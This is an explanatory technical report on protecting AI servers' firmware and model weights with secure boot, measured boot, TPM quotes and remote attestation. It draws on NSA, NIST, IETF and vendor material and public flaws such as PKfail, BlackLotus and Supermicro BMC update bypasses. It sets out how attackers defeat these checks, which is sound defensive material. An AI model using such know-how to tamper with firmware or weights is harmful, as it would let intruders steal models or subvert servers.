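# Hardware-rooted attestation and secure boot for AI workloads in data centres and air-gapped classified enclaves

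## The machines, the threats and the basic terms

Hardware-rooted attestation lets one computer prove to another what firmware and software it is running, using a signing key held inside a chip. Secure boot is simpler and works within a single machine. At start-up, each piece of code checks the next and refuses to run it without an approved signature. Both matter for AI because an AI server contains dozens of small computers besides its main processors. Several of them can reach the memory that holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produced, and often the most valuable file on the machine) while the model runs. An intruder who controls one of these could copy or alter the weights, and researchers have demonstrated an attack in which tampered hardware changed a model's answers.

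### Inside one AI server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a convenient example because NVIDIA publishes an inventory of the server's firmware, the low-level software that controls each piece of hardware. According to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, firmware is stored in the hardware's non-volatile memory, so it survives when the power goes off. On a server, that memory is usually a flash chip. The inventory in NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* has 21 entries, most with their own version number. Some entries cover several identical parts, such as the eight GPUs and eight ConnectX-8 network cards that NVIDIA's *Appendix* on node configurations lists for each B300 server.

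| Part | Job | Reach into memory |
|---|---|---|
| Main processors (CPUs) | Run the operating system | All host memory, except areas that the hardware shields |
| GPUs | Hold the weights and do most of the model's arithmetic | Their own memory, and host memory by direct memory access |
| GPU switches (NVSwitch) | Carry data between GPUs | No direct reach, but traffic between GPUs passes through them |
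| Network cards (ConnectX-8) | Link the server to others | Host memory and, in many AI clusters, GPU memory |
| Data processing unit, or DPU (BlueField-3) | A network card with its own processors and operating system | Host memory by direct memory access |
| Drives | Store files | Host memory by direct memory access |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Manages the server, even when the main processors are off | Host memory, on some models |

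The rest of the inventory consists of PCIe switches (which connect the cards to the processors), power supplies, programmable logic chips, a second management controller on the GPU tray, and security chips.

Direct memory access lets a device read or write memory without the main processor handling each transfer. AI servers need it for speed. A piece of hardware called the IOMMU limits which parts of memory each device may access, but it enforces only the limits that the host's firmware and operating system have set.

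Larger systems have more of these parts. In the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, the GPU switches have their own trays. NVIDIA's release notes (2026) list an operating system, start-up firmware and a BMC for each switch tray, which makes the tray a complete server.

The BMC has the widest powers of any part in the table except the main processors. Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, a talk on the security of these controllers, described it as "an always-on server attached to your server". It has its own processor, memory, flash chip, Linux system and user accounts. It starts before any host firmware runs, and only cutting the mains power stops it. With one login, an administrator can use the keyboard and screen, choose the boot disk, control the server's power and update firmware. On some models the BMC can also read and write host memory, which the operating system cannot detect. Moore's examples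 of this memory access come from 2019 research on HPE and Dell controllers. They do not establish that the BMC in a current AI server has the same access, but an operator has good reason to check whether it does.

Security software on the operating system misses all of this because it runs on the main processors and can inspect only what the operating system can, while the BMC's code runs on another chip. In joint guidance issued in June 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged endpoint detection software, anti-malware suites and kernel hardening ineffective against a compromised BMC, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. Reinstalling the operating system does not help either, as Moore pointed out, because it rewrites the host's disk but not the BMC's flash.

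The agencies put attestation by TPM on the same list. A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a security chip or firmware component that stores measurements of start-up code and signs reports of them. It relies on other components to send it those measurements. If none of them sends a measurement of the BMC's firmware, the TPM's signed report can be genuine and still contain nothing about the BMC. The agencies warned that the presence of a TPM does not guarantee that anyone collects this data. The first question about any attestation scheme is therefore which parts of the server it covers.

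### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, a change of one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash can therefore stand in for a firmware image of many megabytes. In attestation, a measurement is usually such a hash.

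A digital signature uses two linked keys, one private and one public. The signer uses the private key to turn the hash of a message into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device. In a certificate chain, a GPU maker might sign a certificate for one of its factories, and the factory might sign one for each chip. A checker that already holds the maker's public key can then verify a chip it has never encountered by checking the factory's certificate and then the chip's.

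A chain of checks starts from a root of trust, the hardware or unchangeable code that every later check relies on and that nothing else checks. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9334 by the internet standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), similarly applies the term to components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence exists about them. A server may have several roots of trust. TechTarget, summarising NIST's guidelines on firmware, describes a disk controller that needs a chain of trust separate from its host's, and the DGX B300's inventory has separate root-of-trust entries for the BMC, the start-up firmware and the GPU tray.

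### Preventing, recording, proving

People often run secure boot, measured boot and attestation together, but they do different jobs.

Secure boot prevents a machine from running start-up code that fails a signature check, because each stage verifies the next before running it. On most servers the rules follow UEFI, the standard for start-up firmware. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes these rules as a policy that the machine enforces using certificates and hashes that system and operating-system vendors have placed in its data stores.

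Measured boot records the code that runs at startup without blocking any of it. Each stage hashes the next and puts the result in protected hardware before handing over control, whether or not anybody approved the code.

Attestation proves. The machine signs its measurements with a key held in hardware and sends them to another machine, which draws its own conclusion.

Suppose a vendor finds a vulnerability in a bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) that it has already signed. A server that never received the notice withdrawing approval will still start the bootloader under secure boot, because the signature is still valid. Measured boot will record the bootloader's hash but won't stop the server from starting. Only attestation sends that hash to a machine with an up-to-date list of which bootloaders are approved, which can then refuse what the server requested. Attestation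 does not replace secure boot, though, because on its own it would let malicious code run until somebody asked for a report.

### The roles in RFC 9334

Vendors use many names for the parties to an attestation, and the IETF document supplies a common set. In one of its examples, a manufacturer protects an AI model by releasing the model, or the key to an encrypted model, only to a device whose protected environment has passed attestation. In a data centre, the device would be a GPU server and a key service would take the manufacturer's role. Birkholz and colleagues define the roles and messages as follows.

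- The attester is the device in question, here the GPU server. It produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state, such as measurements and configuration.
- The verifier checks the evidence against a policy that its owner has set.
- The relying party is whoever has to act on the answer, here the key service.
- Endorsements are signed statements, typically from the manufacturer, that vouch for the device's ability to measure and sign honestly. A certificate for a chip's signing key is one.
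- Reference values are the approved measurements with which the verifier compares the evidence.
- The attestation result is the verifier's signed verdict. It may be a bare yes or no, or a longer list of findings.

An AI server is what the document calls a composite device. Each GPU and network card may be an attester with its own key, and a lead attester gathers their evidence and passes it on with a description of how the components fit together. One company can also fill several roles. For example, a GPU vendor fills three if it certifies its chips, publishes the approved measurements and runs an online verifier. This is convenient as long as the customer can reach the vendor.

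### One request, from nonce to verdict

A GPU server has started up and needs the key to an encrypted model.

1. The server asks the key service for the key. The key service obtains a nonce from the verifier and passes it to the server. A nonce is a fresh random number, and it prevents the server from sending an old answer again.
2. Hardware in the server signs the measurements together with the nonce. The server sends this evidence to the key service along with its certificates.
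3. The key service forwards the evidence to the verifier without interpreting it.
4. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to a manufacturer's key that it already holds, and consults revocation data, the vendor's current statement of which certificates nobody should trust any more. It checks the signature and makes sure that the nonce is the one it issued.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values, applies its policy, and returns a signed attestation result.
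6. The key service applies a policy of its own and either releases the key or refuses.

Step 6 is needed because the verifier has established only that the server is a genuine product in an approved state, and thousands of servers belonging to other people would pass the same test. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. A key service likewise needs a list of its own machines.

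The document calls this arrangement the background-check model, after employers who consult a third party about an applicant. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence directly to the verifier and then shows the signed result to anyone who asks. In either model, the request can fail because the verifier rejects the evidence, the relying party rejects the result, or the verifier is unreachable. The verifier is normally unreachable at an isolated site that cannot contact the vendor's services.

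How recent is the information? The nonce shows that the server signed the evidence after the verifier issued the nonce. It does not show when the server took the measurements. For that the verifier needs one more figure, the time between measurement and signing by the server's own clock, and it has to have grounds to believe that clock. The age of a measurement at the moment of the verdict is then at most

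(time of verdict − time the nonce went out) + (time of signing − time of measurement),

where the verifier's clock supplies the first bracket and the server's clock the second. If the exchange took two seconds and the server last started 30 days ago, the signature is two seconds old at most and the start-up measurements are 30 days old. Malware that arrived in a running program last week would not appear in them. And the state of the machine may change immediately after it signs, a race that, as the IETF document concedes, no scheme removes. A policy can only set how old an answer may be.

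None of this protects anything unless a failed check has consequences. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, notes that a verifier that only logs results nobody reads has no effect on security. It also says operators hesitate to enforce the results because AI supercomputers have almost no slack and one faulty signal can cause hardware worth millions to be rejected.

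### Air gaps, classified enclaves and four adversaries

An air-gapped network has no connection to outside systems. Data enters and leaves only by controlled transfer, for instance on discs that staff inspect first. A classified enclave is a separately accredited network and facility for classified work, and many are air-gapped. Hardware makers also use "enclave" for a processor feature, an isolated area whose memory the host's administrator cannot read. Trusted execution environment (TEE) is the less confusing name for it.

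Four kinds of adversary threaten an AI server. One is a remote intruder, who enters over a network, perhaps through a software flaw or an exposed management port, and then tries to install malware in firmware, where it will survive reinstalling the operating system. An air gap greatly hinders this intruder because it removes the direct route in and leaves no easy route out for stolen weights, though an infected file can still cross in a controlled transfer.

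A malicious administrator already has access to the system. Anand Kashyap, chief executive of the security company Fortanix, described the problem in an August 2026 commentary for Federal News Network. Administrators are supposed to be able to inspect the systems they run, and on most machines that includes reading whatever a model is processing, because the data is unencrypted in memory. An outsider with an administrator's stolen password can do the same. Fortanix sells protection against this threat, so Kashyap has a commercial interest, but his point about air gaps holds regardless of the product, because a console login works just as well on a machine with no internet connection.

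A supply-chain attacker alters the hardware or firmware before the owner receives it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes server designs, introduces its attestation design with questions such as whether a network adapter still contains the firmware its manufacturer installed. The group argues that cloud companies cannot rely on procurement agreements to answer this question, since a product is exposed at every stage from design and manufacture through shipping to installation. An air gap does not stop this attack, because the owner carries the altered part across it.

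Someone with physical access, such as a repair technician or a thief who takes a server from a field site, can open the case, attach probes or swap a chip. Locks and guards help against the thief, but the air gap itself does not. Birkholz and colleagues note that possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so an owner may want a verifier to accept only devices kept on the owner's premises.

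Attestation is relevant to all four, but it has limits that its sellers sometimes leave out. The mathematics verifies only the signature, so Kashyap's claim that a relying party can "mathematically confirm that the environment is exactly what it claims to be" is too strong. An attacker who extracts a device's signing key, or who corrupts the factory process that installed it, can forge evidence that passes every check in the list above.

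### What a good verdict leaves open

The IETF document refers to systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and the qualification is needed because a passing result shows only that the measurements match values somebody approved. The approved code may still have flaws, and the Trusted Computing Group assumes that most software always will. The group says a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit of the code. If a government compels a cloud company to deploy a doctored build, the company can approve that build's hash, and customers who see only the hash can't tell that the build was doctored. A match also doesn't rule out side channels, in which a hostile host infers secrets from traces such as timing.

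An operator can use attestation to prove that a server loaded the approved file of model weights, but the file's hash does not show whether the model gives accurate answers or resists manipulation. A server can pass every hardware check while running an approved model that gives dangerous advice. The term can be confusing because some writers on AI governance also use it for claims about a model's behaviour. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, for example, applies "attestation" to claims about performance, fairness and robustness. Support for those claims has to come from testing the model.

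## Secure boot: each stage checks the next before running it

If an attacker can rewrite the first instructions a processor runs when it powers on, no later check helps, because the attacker's code would be doing the checking. Secure boot therefore needs a root of trust that nobody can rewrite.

### The ROM and the fuses

Chip makers store the first boot code in read-only memory (ROM) on the chip. They can't patch it afterwards, so they keep it short. It finds the next piece of code, checks it and then runs it.

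NVIDIA describes this sequence publicly for its BlueField DPU. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, it runs as follows.

1. The chip starts its ROM code.
2. The ROM code reads a public key from storage outside the chip and compares the key's hash with one held in fuses on the chip. The factory can blow these tiny electrical links once, and nobody can restore them.
3. If the hashes match, the ROM code uses the key to check the signature on the first piece of boot code, which also comes from external storage.
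4. That code checks the next piece before passing control to it, and so on up the chain. After a failed check, the device halts or enters a special state.

The fuses hold a hash because a whole key would take too much space. A 4,096-bit RSA key needs more than 4,000 fuses, while a SHA-256 hash needs 256. An attacker who rewrites the external storage can replace the key but not the hash, so the new key fails at step 2. NVIDIA fuses the hash of its own key into secured BlueField devices. An owner can query a device's lifecycle state, where "GA Secured" means secure boot is on.

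Storing a key's hash in fuses causes problems if the private key leaks. Intel introduced a comparable anchor for the firmware of its main processors, Boot Guard, in 2014. *PKfail untrusted platform keys undermine secure boot on UEFI ecosystem* recounts that the firmware security company Binarly found in 2023 that several manufacturers had shipped products relying on Boot Guard keys whose private halves had leaked. Binarly (2025) explained that those products were still vulnerable two years later because nobody can change the fused hash. Some chips can store several key hashes and cancel them individually, and buyers have reason to ask about this before ordering.

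### Four lists on the main processor

BlueField's boot chain covers only the DPU. GPUs have their own, and the main processor uses UEFI Secure Boot, which relies on four stores of certificates and hashes. NSA's guidance explains what each store does and whose signature is required to change it.

| Store | Contents | Purpose | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One certificate, normally the server maker's | Controls changes to the key exchange keys | The holder of the platform key's private half |
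| Key exchange keys (KEK) | Certificates, normally from the server maker and Microsoft | Control changes to the two lists below | The platform key's holder |
| Allowed list (db) | Certificates and hashes of approved code | Permits code to run | The holder of a key exchange key or the platform key |
| Forbidden list (dbx) | Certificates and hashes of code that has lost approval | Stops code from running | The holder of a key exchange key or the platform key |

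Before running a program, the firmware checks it against the forbidden list. A match blocks the program even if its signature is valid. If there is no match, the firmware checks the allowed list and runs the program only if it matches an entry there.

Those signatures control changes made through software, but someone at the firmware's setup menu can restore the factory keys and, on many machines, turn Secure Boot off. A BMC login provides the keyboard and screen access needed to do this remotely.

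The guidance divides start-up into six phases. Secure Boot begins only in the second, after the firmware has initialised the basic hardware, so it cannot verify the code that starts it, and a fused key has to be used instead. The firmware then loads drivers for storage, graphics and networking, chooses a boot device and checks the bootloader. After that, software does the checking, and the bootloader usually checks the kernel, the core of the operating system.

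Linux normally adds a step. Microsoft signs a small program called Shim, which adds its own allowed and forbidden lists. Linux distributors put their own certificates in the allowed list so they don't need Microsoft's signature on every kernel. The kernel may also require drivers to be signed, depending on how the administrator has configured it.

A server can start normally without having checked every component. According to the guidance, firmware in fast-boot modes may skip checks on components that it uses often or that have not changed. A server can also start when a component is blocked, as long as the boot does not need that component. For example, if the forbidden list blocks the code for a RAID controller (a card that manages several disks), the server can still start from another disk controller.

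The factory lists are also broad, because manufacturers want their machines to run most mainstream operating systems. A GPU server meant for a single Linux build will also start many others. An owner can shorten the lists, and in 2020 the NSA encouraged administrators of national security systems to do this rather than disable Secure Boot over compatibility problems, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases UEFI Secure Boot Customization report*. Customizing the lists means extra work at every change. If each machine has a different platform key, for instance, the owner has to sign a change to the key exchange keys separately for every server.

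### Rollback protection

An attacker who cannot forge a signature may instead install older firmware, whose signature is still valid, and exploit a flaw that the vendor has since fixed.

Rollback protection closes this route with a version floor, the lowest version number the device will accept. The device stores the floor in fuses or protected memory, where ordinary software can't lower it. Each firmware image carries its version number in its signed part, and the boot code refuses any image whose number is below the floor. After a successful update, the device can raise the floor. The operator then can't return to the older release even if the new one is unstable, which is a reason to raise the floor only for security fixes.

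UEFI's forbidden list instead blocks old code by listing the hash of each bad file. The list has to fit in limited memory and needs a new entry for every bad file, whereas a single minimum version number rules out all earlier versions.

A feature list is weak evidence that a particular board has this protection. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists "anti-rollback" as a built-in feature of its recent server families, but notes that certain features may not apply to all products. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), a Binarly study of Supermicro's BMCs, found that the BMC firmware on a board from one of those families, the X13SEM-F, could be rolled back from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33.

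### A chip that holds the others in reset

Some server makers add a separate root-of-trust chip instead of relying on every processor to check its own firmware. This chip has its own unchangeable code and keys, and it controls the reset line, a wire that can keep another processor from starting. When power arrives, the chip holds the BMC or the main processor in reset and checks the signature on the contents of that processor's boot flash. It releases the processor only if the check succeeds. If the check fails, a design with a backup flash can copy a good image from it and try again. In many designs the chip also sits between the processor and its flash and can block writes to protected areas while the server runs.

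The chip checks the flash before the BMC executes any instructions, so malware on the BMC cannot switch off the check. But the chip checks only the regions of flash that its configuration covers, and any code that the processor loads later from elsewhere needs its own check.

### Test keys in finished products

A server maker is supposed to generate its own platform key and keep the private half secret, but many did not. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies start-up firmware to hardware makers, gives them a sample key for development, and some makers left that key in the products they sold. Binarly disclosed the problem in July 2024 and named it PKfail.

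CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a notice from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, explains that anyone who obtains the private half of such a key can get malicious start-up code approved while Secure Boot stays on. At least one private half had already leaked, and Binarly found it in a public code repository, in an encrypted file with a four-character password.

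Many of the certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP", but CERT/CC pointed out that UEFI had no automatic check to reject keys with those labels.

Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found an untrusted platform key in more than 10 per cent of them. The affected images dated from May 2012 to June 2024, covered almost 900 devices and contained 22 different untrusted keys. *PKfail* (2024), a set of Binarly slides, reports that users had uploaded 10,095 images to the company's free scanner, and 791 of them had such a key. Neither collection is a random sample of the servers in use, but the share was near a tenth in both.

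Data-centre hardware was among the products affected. In statements CERT/CC collected, Fujitsu named its data-centre servers, Supermicro said its latest firmware no longer had the problem, and Intel said it no longer supported the listed products. Phoenix Technologies, a competitor of AMI, said that every independent firmware supplier had at some time seen a customer fail to replace the test keys. The remedy is a firmware update from the server maker or, where none is available, a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the platform key.

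### Signed bootloaders with holes in them

In both BootHole and BlackLotus, an attacker exploited a programming error in a genuine bootloader with a valid signature, and neither involved a stolen key.

In 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole (CVE-2020-10713), a flaw in GRUB, the bootloader on most Linux servers. A malformed configuration file could make GRUB run an attacker's code before the operating system started. The flaw affected several generations of GRUB. The developers released corrected versions, but vendors also had to add the old ones to the forbidden list. According to NSA's guidance, some older machines did not have enough memory for all the new entries.

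BlackLotus, malware that was offered for sale, exploited a comparable flaw in the Windows bootloader (CVE-2022-21894). An infected machine would report that Secure Boot was active and enforcing, although the allowed and forbidden lists no longer had any effect from the bootloader onwards. The malware then installed its own values so that later boots would accept its files.

Microsoft patched the bootloader, but in June 2023 NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* warned administrators not to consider the threat fully remedied, because the unpatched bootloaders were not yet on the forbidden list and Secure Boot would still accept them. According to the agency's later guidance, one difficulty was that the hashes of all the vulnerable bootloaders would not fit into the memory of many devices. Further patches and new checks inside the bootloader eventually dealt with the problem.

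A Windows bootloader flaw can also expose Linux GPU servers, because the firmware checks signatures against its allowed list and has no record of which operating system the owner meant to run. As long as Microsoft's Windows certificate is on that list, the server will start a signed Windows bootloader, including a vulnerable one that an intruder has copied onto the disk. Some Linux operators remove the certificate, an option that NSA's guidance mentions. Most Linux machines, however, would no longer start if their operators removed the separate Microsoft certificate that covers Shim.

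### Supermicro's three rounds of repairs

A BMC accepts new firmware through its management interface and should check the firmware's signature before writing anything to flash. On many Supermicro boards, the BMC read the list of regions covered by the signature from the uploaded file itself. Ivanov calls this a design flaw because whoever prepared the file could influence what the BMC checked. NVIDIA's offensive security team found the original flaw, and Supermicro published a fix in January 2025. Binarly bypassed that fix and the next one.

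Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, gives the history for two boards.

| Disclosed | X12STW-F | X13SEM-F |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237, fix in 01.06.17 | – |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937, fix in 01.07.09 | CVE-2025-6198, fix in 01.05.02 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006, fix in 01.08.08 | CVE-2025-12007, fix in 01.06.10 |

Ivanov examined the last two versions and concluded that they block this whole class of attack. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for January 2026 lists about 120 affected boards and management modules, each with its own fixed version. One is the H13DSG-OM, which Supermicro's site lists as a product for AMD's MI300X AI accelerator. The fix for that board is in version 01.06.10. Some boards need an intermediate release first, so operators have to read the release notes before updating.

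To use these flaws, an attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC or has to trick an administrator into installing the file, as Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* suggests. Supermicro knew of no malicious use. The requirement makes a first break-in harder, but the main danger comes afterwards, because altered BMC firmware survives a password change and an operating system reinstall. In a January 2026 press release, Binarly warned that an implant in an AI cluster could survive the cleaning of a server between customers and expose the next customer's models. Binarly sells firmware scanning and benefits from such warnings, but its reasoning is sound if the cleaning rewrites only the host's disks.

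The X13SEM-F's hardware root of trust should have caught altered firmware at the next start, but it did not. Ivanov found that it checked only the BMC's bootloader, so a modified kernel ran unchecked. An earlier Binarly study had found test keys in the start-up checks of Supermicro's root of trust. Supermicro replied that a further check used production keys, but CVE-2025-6198 later showed that this check could also fail.

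Two weaknesses remained after the January 2026 repair. First, Supermicro had not changed its signing keys. The new firmware rejects older images because their internal layout differs, which happens to prevent rollback on these boards but is less dependable than a new key or a version floor. Second, the new check on the X13SEM-F runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, while the earlier one ran in a more protected environment beside it, so an intruder who already has full control of the BMC could bypass the new check.

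### What the official guidance asks for

An administrator who checked only that Secure Boot was on would miss most of the failures above. NSA guidance from December 2025 recommends testing every new machine on arrival and checking the contents of the four stores as well as whether Secure Boot is on. Administrators should confirm that Secure Boot is enforcing its rules, since it blocks nothing in setup, audit or permissive mode. They should then check whose certificates are installed. A normal machine has a platform key from its manufacturer, key exchange keys from the manufacturer and Microsoft, and Microsoft certificates on the allowed list. Those Microsoft certificates may be the 2011 edition, the 2023 edition or both, because the older ones were due to start expiring in June 2026.

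The guidance names these signs of trouble:

- a test or demonstration certificate anywhere, above all as the platform key;
- an empty platform key, key exchange key or allowed list (an empty forbidden list is not necessarily a fault);
- a certificate or hash in the wrong store, such as a key exchange certificate on the allowed list;
- the Compatibility Support Module, a firmware setting for older operating systems, switched on.

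The NSA also warns against inferring that Secure Boot is on because a machine has a TPM or encrypts its disks, since TPMs and disk encryption both work without Secure Boot. For most faults, the NSA's first remedy is to restore the factory certificates from the setup menu. On a machine with PKfail, that could restore the test key, so the administrator needs the firmware update instead.

The NSA's checks concern the main processor, but *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-193, May 2018) covers the whole machine. Regenscheid (2018) calls for mechanisms that protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover from them quickly and securely. In the draft a year earlier, Regenscheid (2017) listed storage and network controllers, graphics processors and service processors (which include BMCs) alongside the start-up firmware, and noted that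 a system may contain tens or hundreds of small controllers.

AMI summarises the three grades in the final guidelines. A platform is protected if all its critical devices meet the protection requirements, even if it cannot repair itself. It is recoverable if those devices can detect corruption and restore good firmware, and resilient if they meet every requirement. Detection has to happen before the altered firmware runs. The Supermicro case illustrates why one grade cannot substitute for another. The update check, a protective measure, failed, and the start-up check that should have backed it up did not cover the kernel.

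SP 800-193 is guidance and binds nobody by itself. The 2017 draft also states that NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of them expressly approve. A buyer for a classified enclave should therefore write the requirement into the contract and name the devices it covers.

The newest of these documents, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026), is specific to AI and applies to data centres and edge sites. It comes from ETSI, a European standards body. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a platform can conform without following the recommendations. A platform shall implement secure boot. External hardware ports such as JTAG, a debugging connection that can give direct access to a chip, shall be disabled after manufacture,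 and nobody shall be able to log in remotely with full administrator privileges. The document only recommends checking a model's integrity before using it and having a safe mode from which an attacked platform can restore itself.

The secure boot requirement is a single sentence that doesn't specify which components it covers. An annex describes tamper-resistant starting code in both the main processor and each AI accelerator, but the annex is informative, so a supplier can conform without following it. A server that verifies its main processor's firmware but not its GPUs' firmware might meet the requirement as written.

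### Why a pass proves nothing at a distance

Secure boot produces no signed statement that the server could send to another machine. Even if the keys are the right ones, the forbidden list is current, and each stage has verified the next, a key service in another building cannot distinguish the server from one that skipped every check.

The key service cannot confirm that Secure Boot is on just by querying the server. According to NSA, an outside party can check Secure Boot's state only through commands that query its configuration, and the results of those commands come through the operating system. Malware that controls the operating system can return any result. The same applies to a BlueField DPU's "GA Secured" reading if it passes through software that an intruder controls.

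A truthful report that secure boot succeeded would show only that the code had an acceptable signature under that machine's own lists, which may contain a test key or lack two years of revocations. The key service most needs to know which bootloader and kernel ran, and that information comes from measured boot and attestation.

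## Measured boot: recording what ran and proving it with a TPM

An ordinary log on the server could list the bootloader and kernel that ran, but malware that took over during start-up could rewrite it before anybody read it. Measured boot therefore keeps a second record in the TPM, where software can add measurements but not remove them.

### The extend rule

A TPM has a small set of platform configuration registers (PCRs), usually 24, and each holds one hash. The registers for start-up normally begin at zero when the machine resets. Software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend a register, which means that the TPM joins the old value to the new measurement, hashes the result and puts that hash back in the same register:

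new value = H(old value || measurement)

The two bars stand for joining end to end. Because the register never grows, it can absorb thousands of measurements.

A toy function shows the effect. Let H(a, b) = (31a + b) mod 97, the remainder when 31a + b is divided by 97. The firmware measures the bootloader as 12, and the bootloader measures the kernel as 45.

| Measurements in order | Register after the first | Register after the second |
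|---|---|---|
| 12, then 45 | 12 | 417 mod 97 = 29 |
| 45, then 12 | 45 | 1,407 mod 97 = 49 |
| 13, then 45 (tampered bootloader) | 13 | 448 mod 97 = 60 |

The second row has the same measurements as the first in a different order, and the result differs. In the third row somebody has altered the bootloader, so its measurement is 13.

The altered bootloader cannot hide this because the firmware extended the register before handing over control. By the time the malicious code runs, the register already holds 13, and the code can only extend it further. To hide the change, it would need a measurement that takes the register from 13 to 29. The toy function is not secure because such a measurement is easy to find. A value of 14 works, since 31 × 13 + 14 is again 417. Real systems use SHA-256 or SHA-384, and with SHA-256 an attacker would need on the order of 2²⁵⁶ guesses to find such a value.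 NVIDIA requires a TPM 2.0 with SHA-256 in each GB300 compute tray. The older TPM 1.2 supports only SHA-1, for which researchers have found collisions (different files with the same hash).

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) is an IETF document about routers and switches, but its account of the TPM applies equally to servers. It gives two conditions for trusting the measurements. First, it must be impossible to reset the registers without also rerunning the code that takes the first measurement. Second, that code must record measurements correctly, because nothing measures it beforehand. If an attacker replaces it, it can run bad firmware while extending the registers with the hash of good firmware. The TPM's maker cannot prevent this, so measured boot still depends on something like the fused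 keys that protect the first code in secure boot.

If a TPM fails to initialise, the Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) also requires the start-up firmware to block access to it until the next power cycle or, if it can't, to disable or reboot the machine. Otherwise, later software might initialise the TPM and fill its empty registers with a false history. In a normal start, the firmware extends a separator into PCRs 0 to 7 just before it tries to load an operating system, so a verifier can tell where the firmware's preparations ended.

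### From quote to verdict

The measurements behind a register value can't be recovered from the value alone. Nobody can work back from 60 to "13, then 45". Each stage therefore also adds an entry to an event log, with the measurement and a hint about what it covers. The log is stored in the host's ordinary memory because the TPM has too little room for it. It is unsigned, but the verifier can still check it against a quote, the TPM's signed report of its registers.

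1. The verifier sends a nonce and a list of the registers it wants.
2. The TPM reads those registers, packages them with the nonce and signs the package inside the chip.
3. The host sends the quote to the verifier along with the event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
5. It replays the log: starting from the register's initial value, it extends each logged measurement in order and compares the final result with the quote.
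6. It compares the log entries with its reference values and applies its policy.

Suppose the tampered bootloader from the toy example ran, so the quote contains 60. Malware on the host could send a false log with 12 and 45. The replay then gives 29, and step 5 fails. With the true log, 13 and 45, the replay gives 60 and step 5 succeeds, but step 6 fails because 13 is not an approved measurement. Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting a device that fails any of these checks or takes too long to answer. They also allow the verifier to skip the log if a register's final value is already on the approved list.

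The switch tray of NVIDIA's GB200 rack system, the generation before the GB300, follows this pattern. An administrator gives the tray's operating system a list of registers and a nonce, and collects a quote signed with ECDSA P-384. NVIDIA says the tray's BMC does not supply TPM quotes, although it collects evidence from other components through a separate protocol, SPDM. An intruder who controls the operating system can therefore withhold a quote, but can't alter one without invalidating the signature.

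A successful replay shows that the log matches the registers, but not that every stage measured everything it ran. If a stage starts a program without measuring it, the program is missing from both the log and the registers, so the two still match.

In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) describe a tool they built to look for such omissions. They ran operating systems in virtual machines with a software TPM, and a relay recorded every command between the two. They used it on Windows and on Linux systems with versions of systemd (the program that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions) from 2020 to 2025. The Linux systems had no common pattern of measurements, and some behaviour had changed without documentation. Systems that measured an encrypted main disk did so inconsistently, which made remote attestation unreliable and could stop the disk from unlocking. Operators can use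 this method to test an operating-system build before writing a policy for it, but not to test a particular server's firmware, because the virtual machine uses its own.

### Tying a signature to a real chip

Malware could also generate its own key pair and sign a correctly formatted quote with false values, so the verifier has to confirm that the signing key is inside a genuine TPM.

Every TPM has an endorsement key, which the chip's maker certifies and whose private half stays in the chip. On most TPMs this key can decrypt but not sign, so the TPM needs a separate attestation key to sign quotes, as *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring start-up firmware, explains. The attestation key is restricted, so the TPM won't use it to sign a quote forged by software on the host.

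That leaves the problem of linking the two keys. Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, outlines the usual method, a challenge that only the right chip can answer:

1. The server sends the endorsement key's certificate and the public half of its attestation key.
2. The verifier follows the certificate up to the TPM's maker. It then picks a random secret and encrypts it so that only the holder of the endorsement key can recover it. The encrypted package also contains a binding to the attestation key's name, a hash of its public half and its properties, including the restriction on signing.
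3. The TPM decrypts the package, but releases the secret only if it holds an attestation key with exactly that name.
4. The server returns the secret. The verifier now knows that both keys are in the same genuine chip, and can issue a certificate for the attestation key.

A manufacturer can do this work in the factory instead. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates*, the switch tray arrives with an attestation key already in its TPM. An authority at the manufacturing facility certifies the key, and that authority's own certificate chains through an intermediate authority for TPM identities to NVIDIA's root. The customer's verifier can then skip the challenge, but it has to trust that the factory certified the right key.

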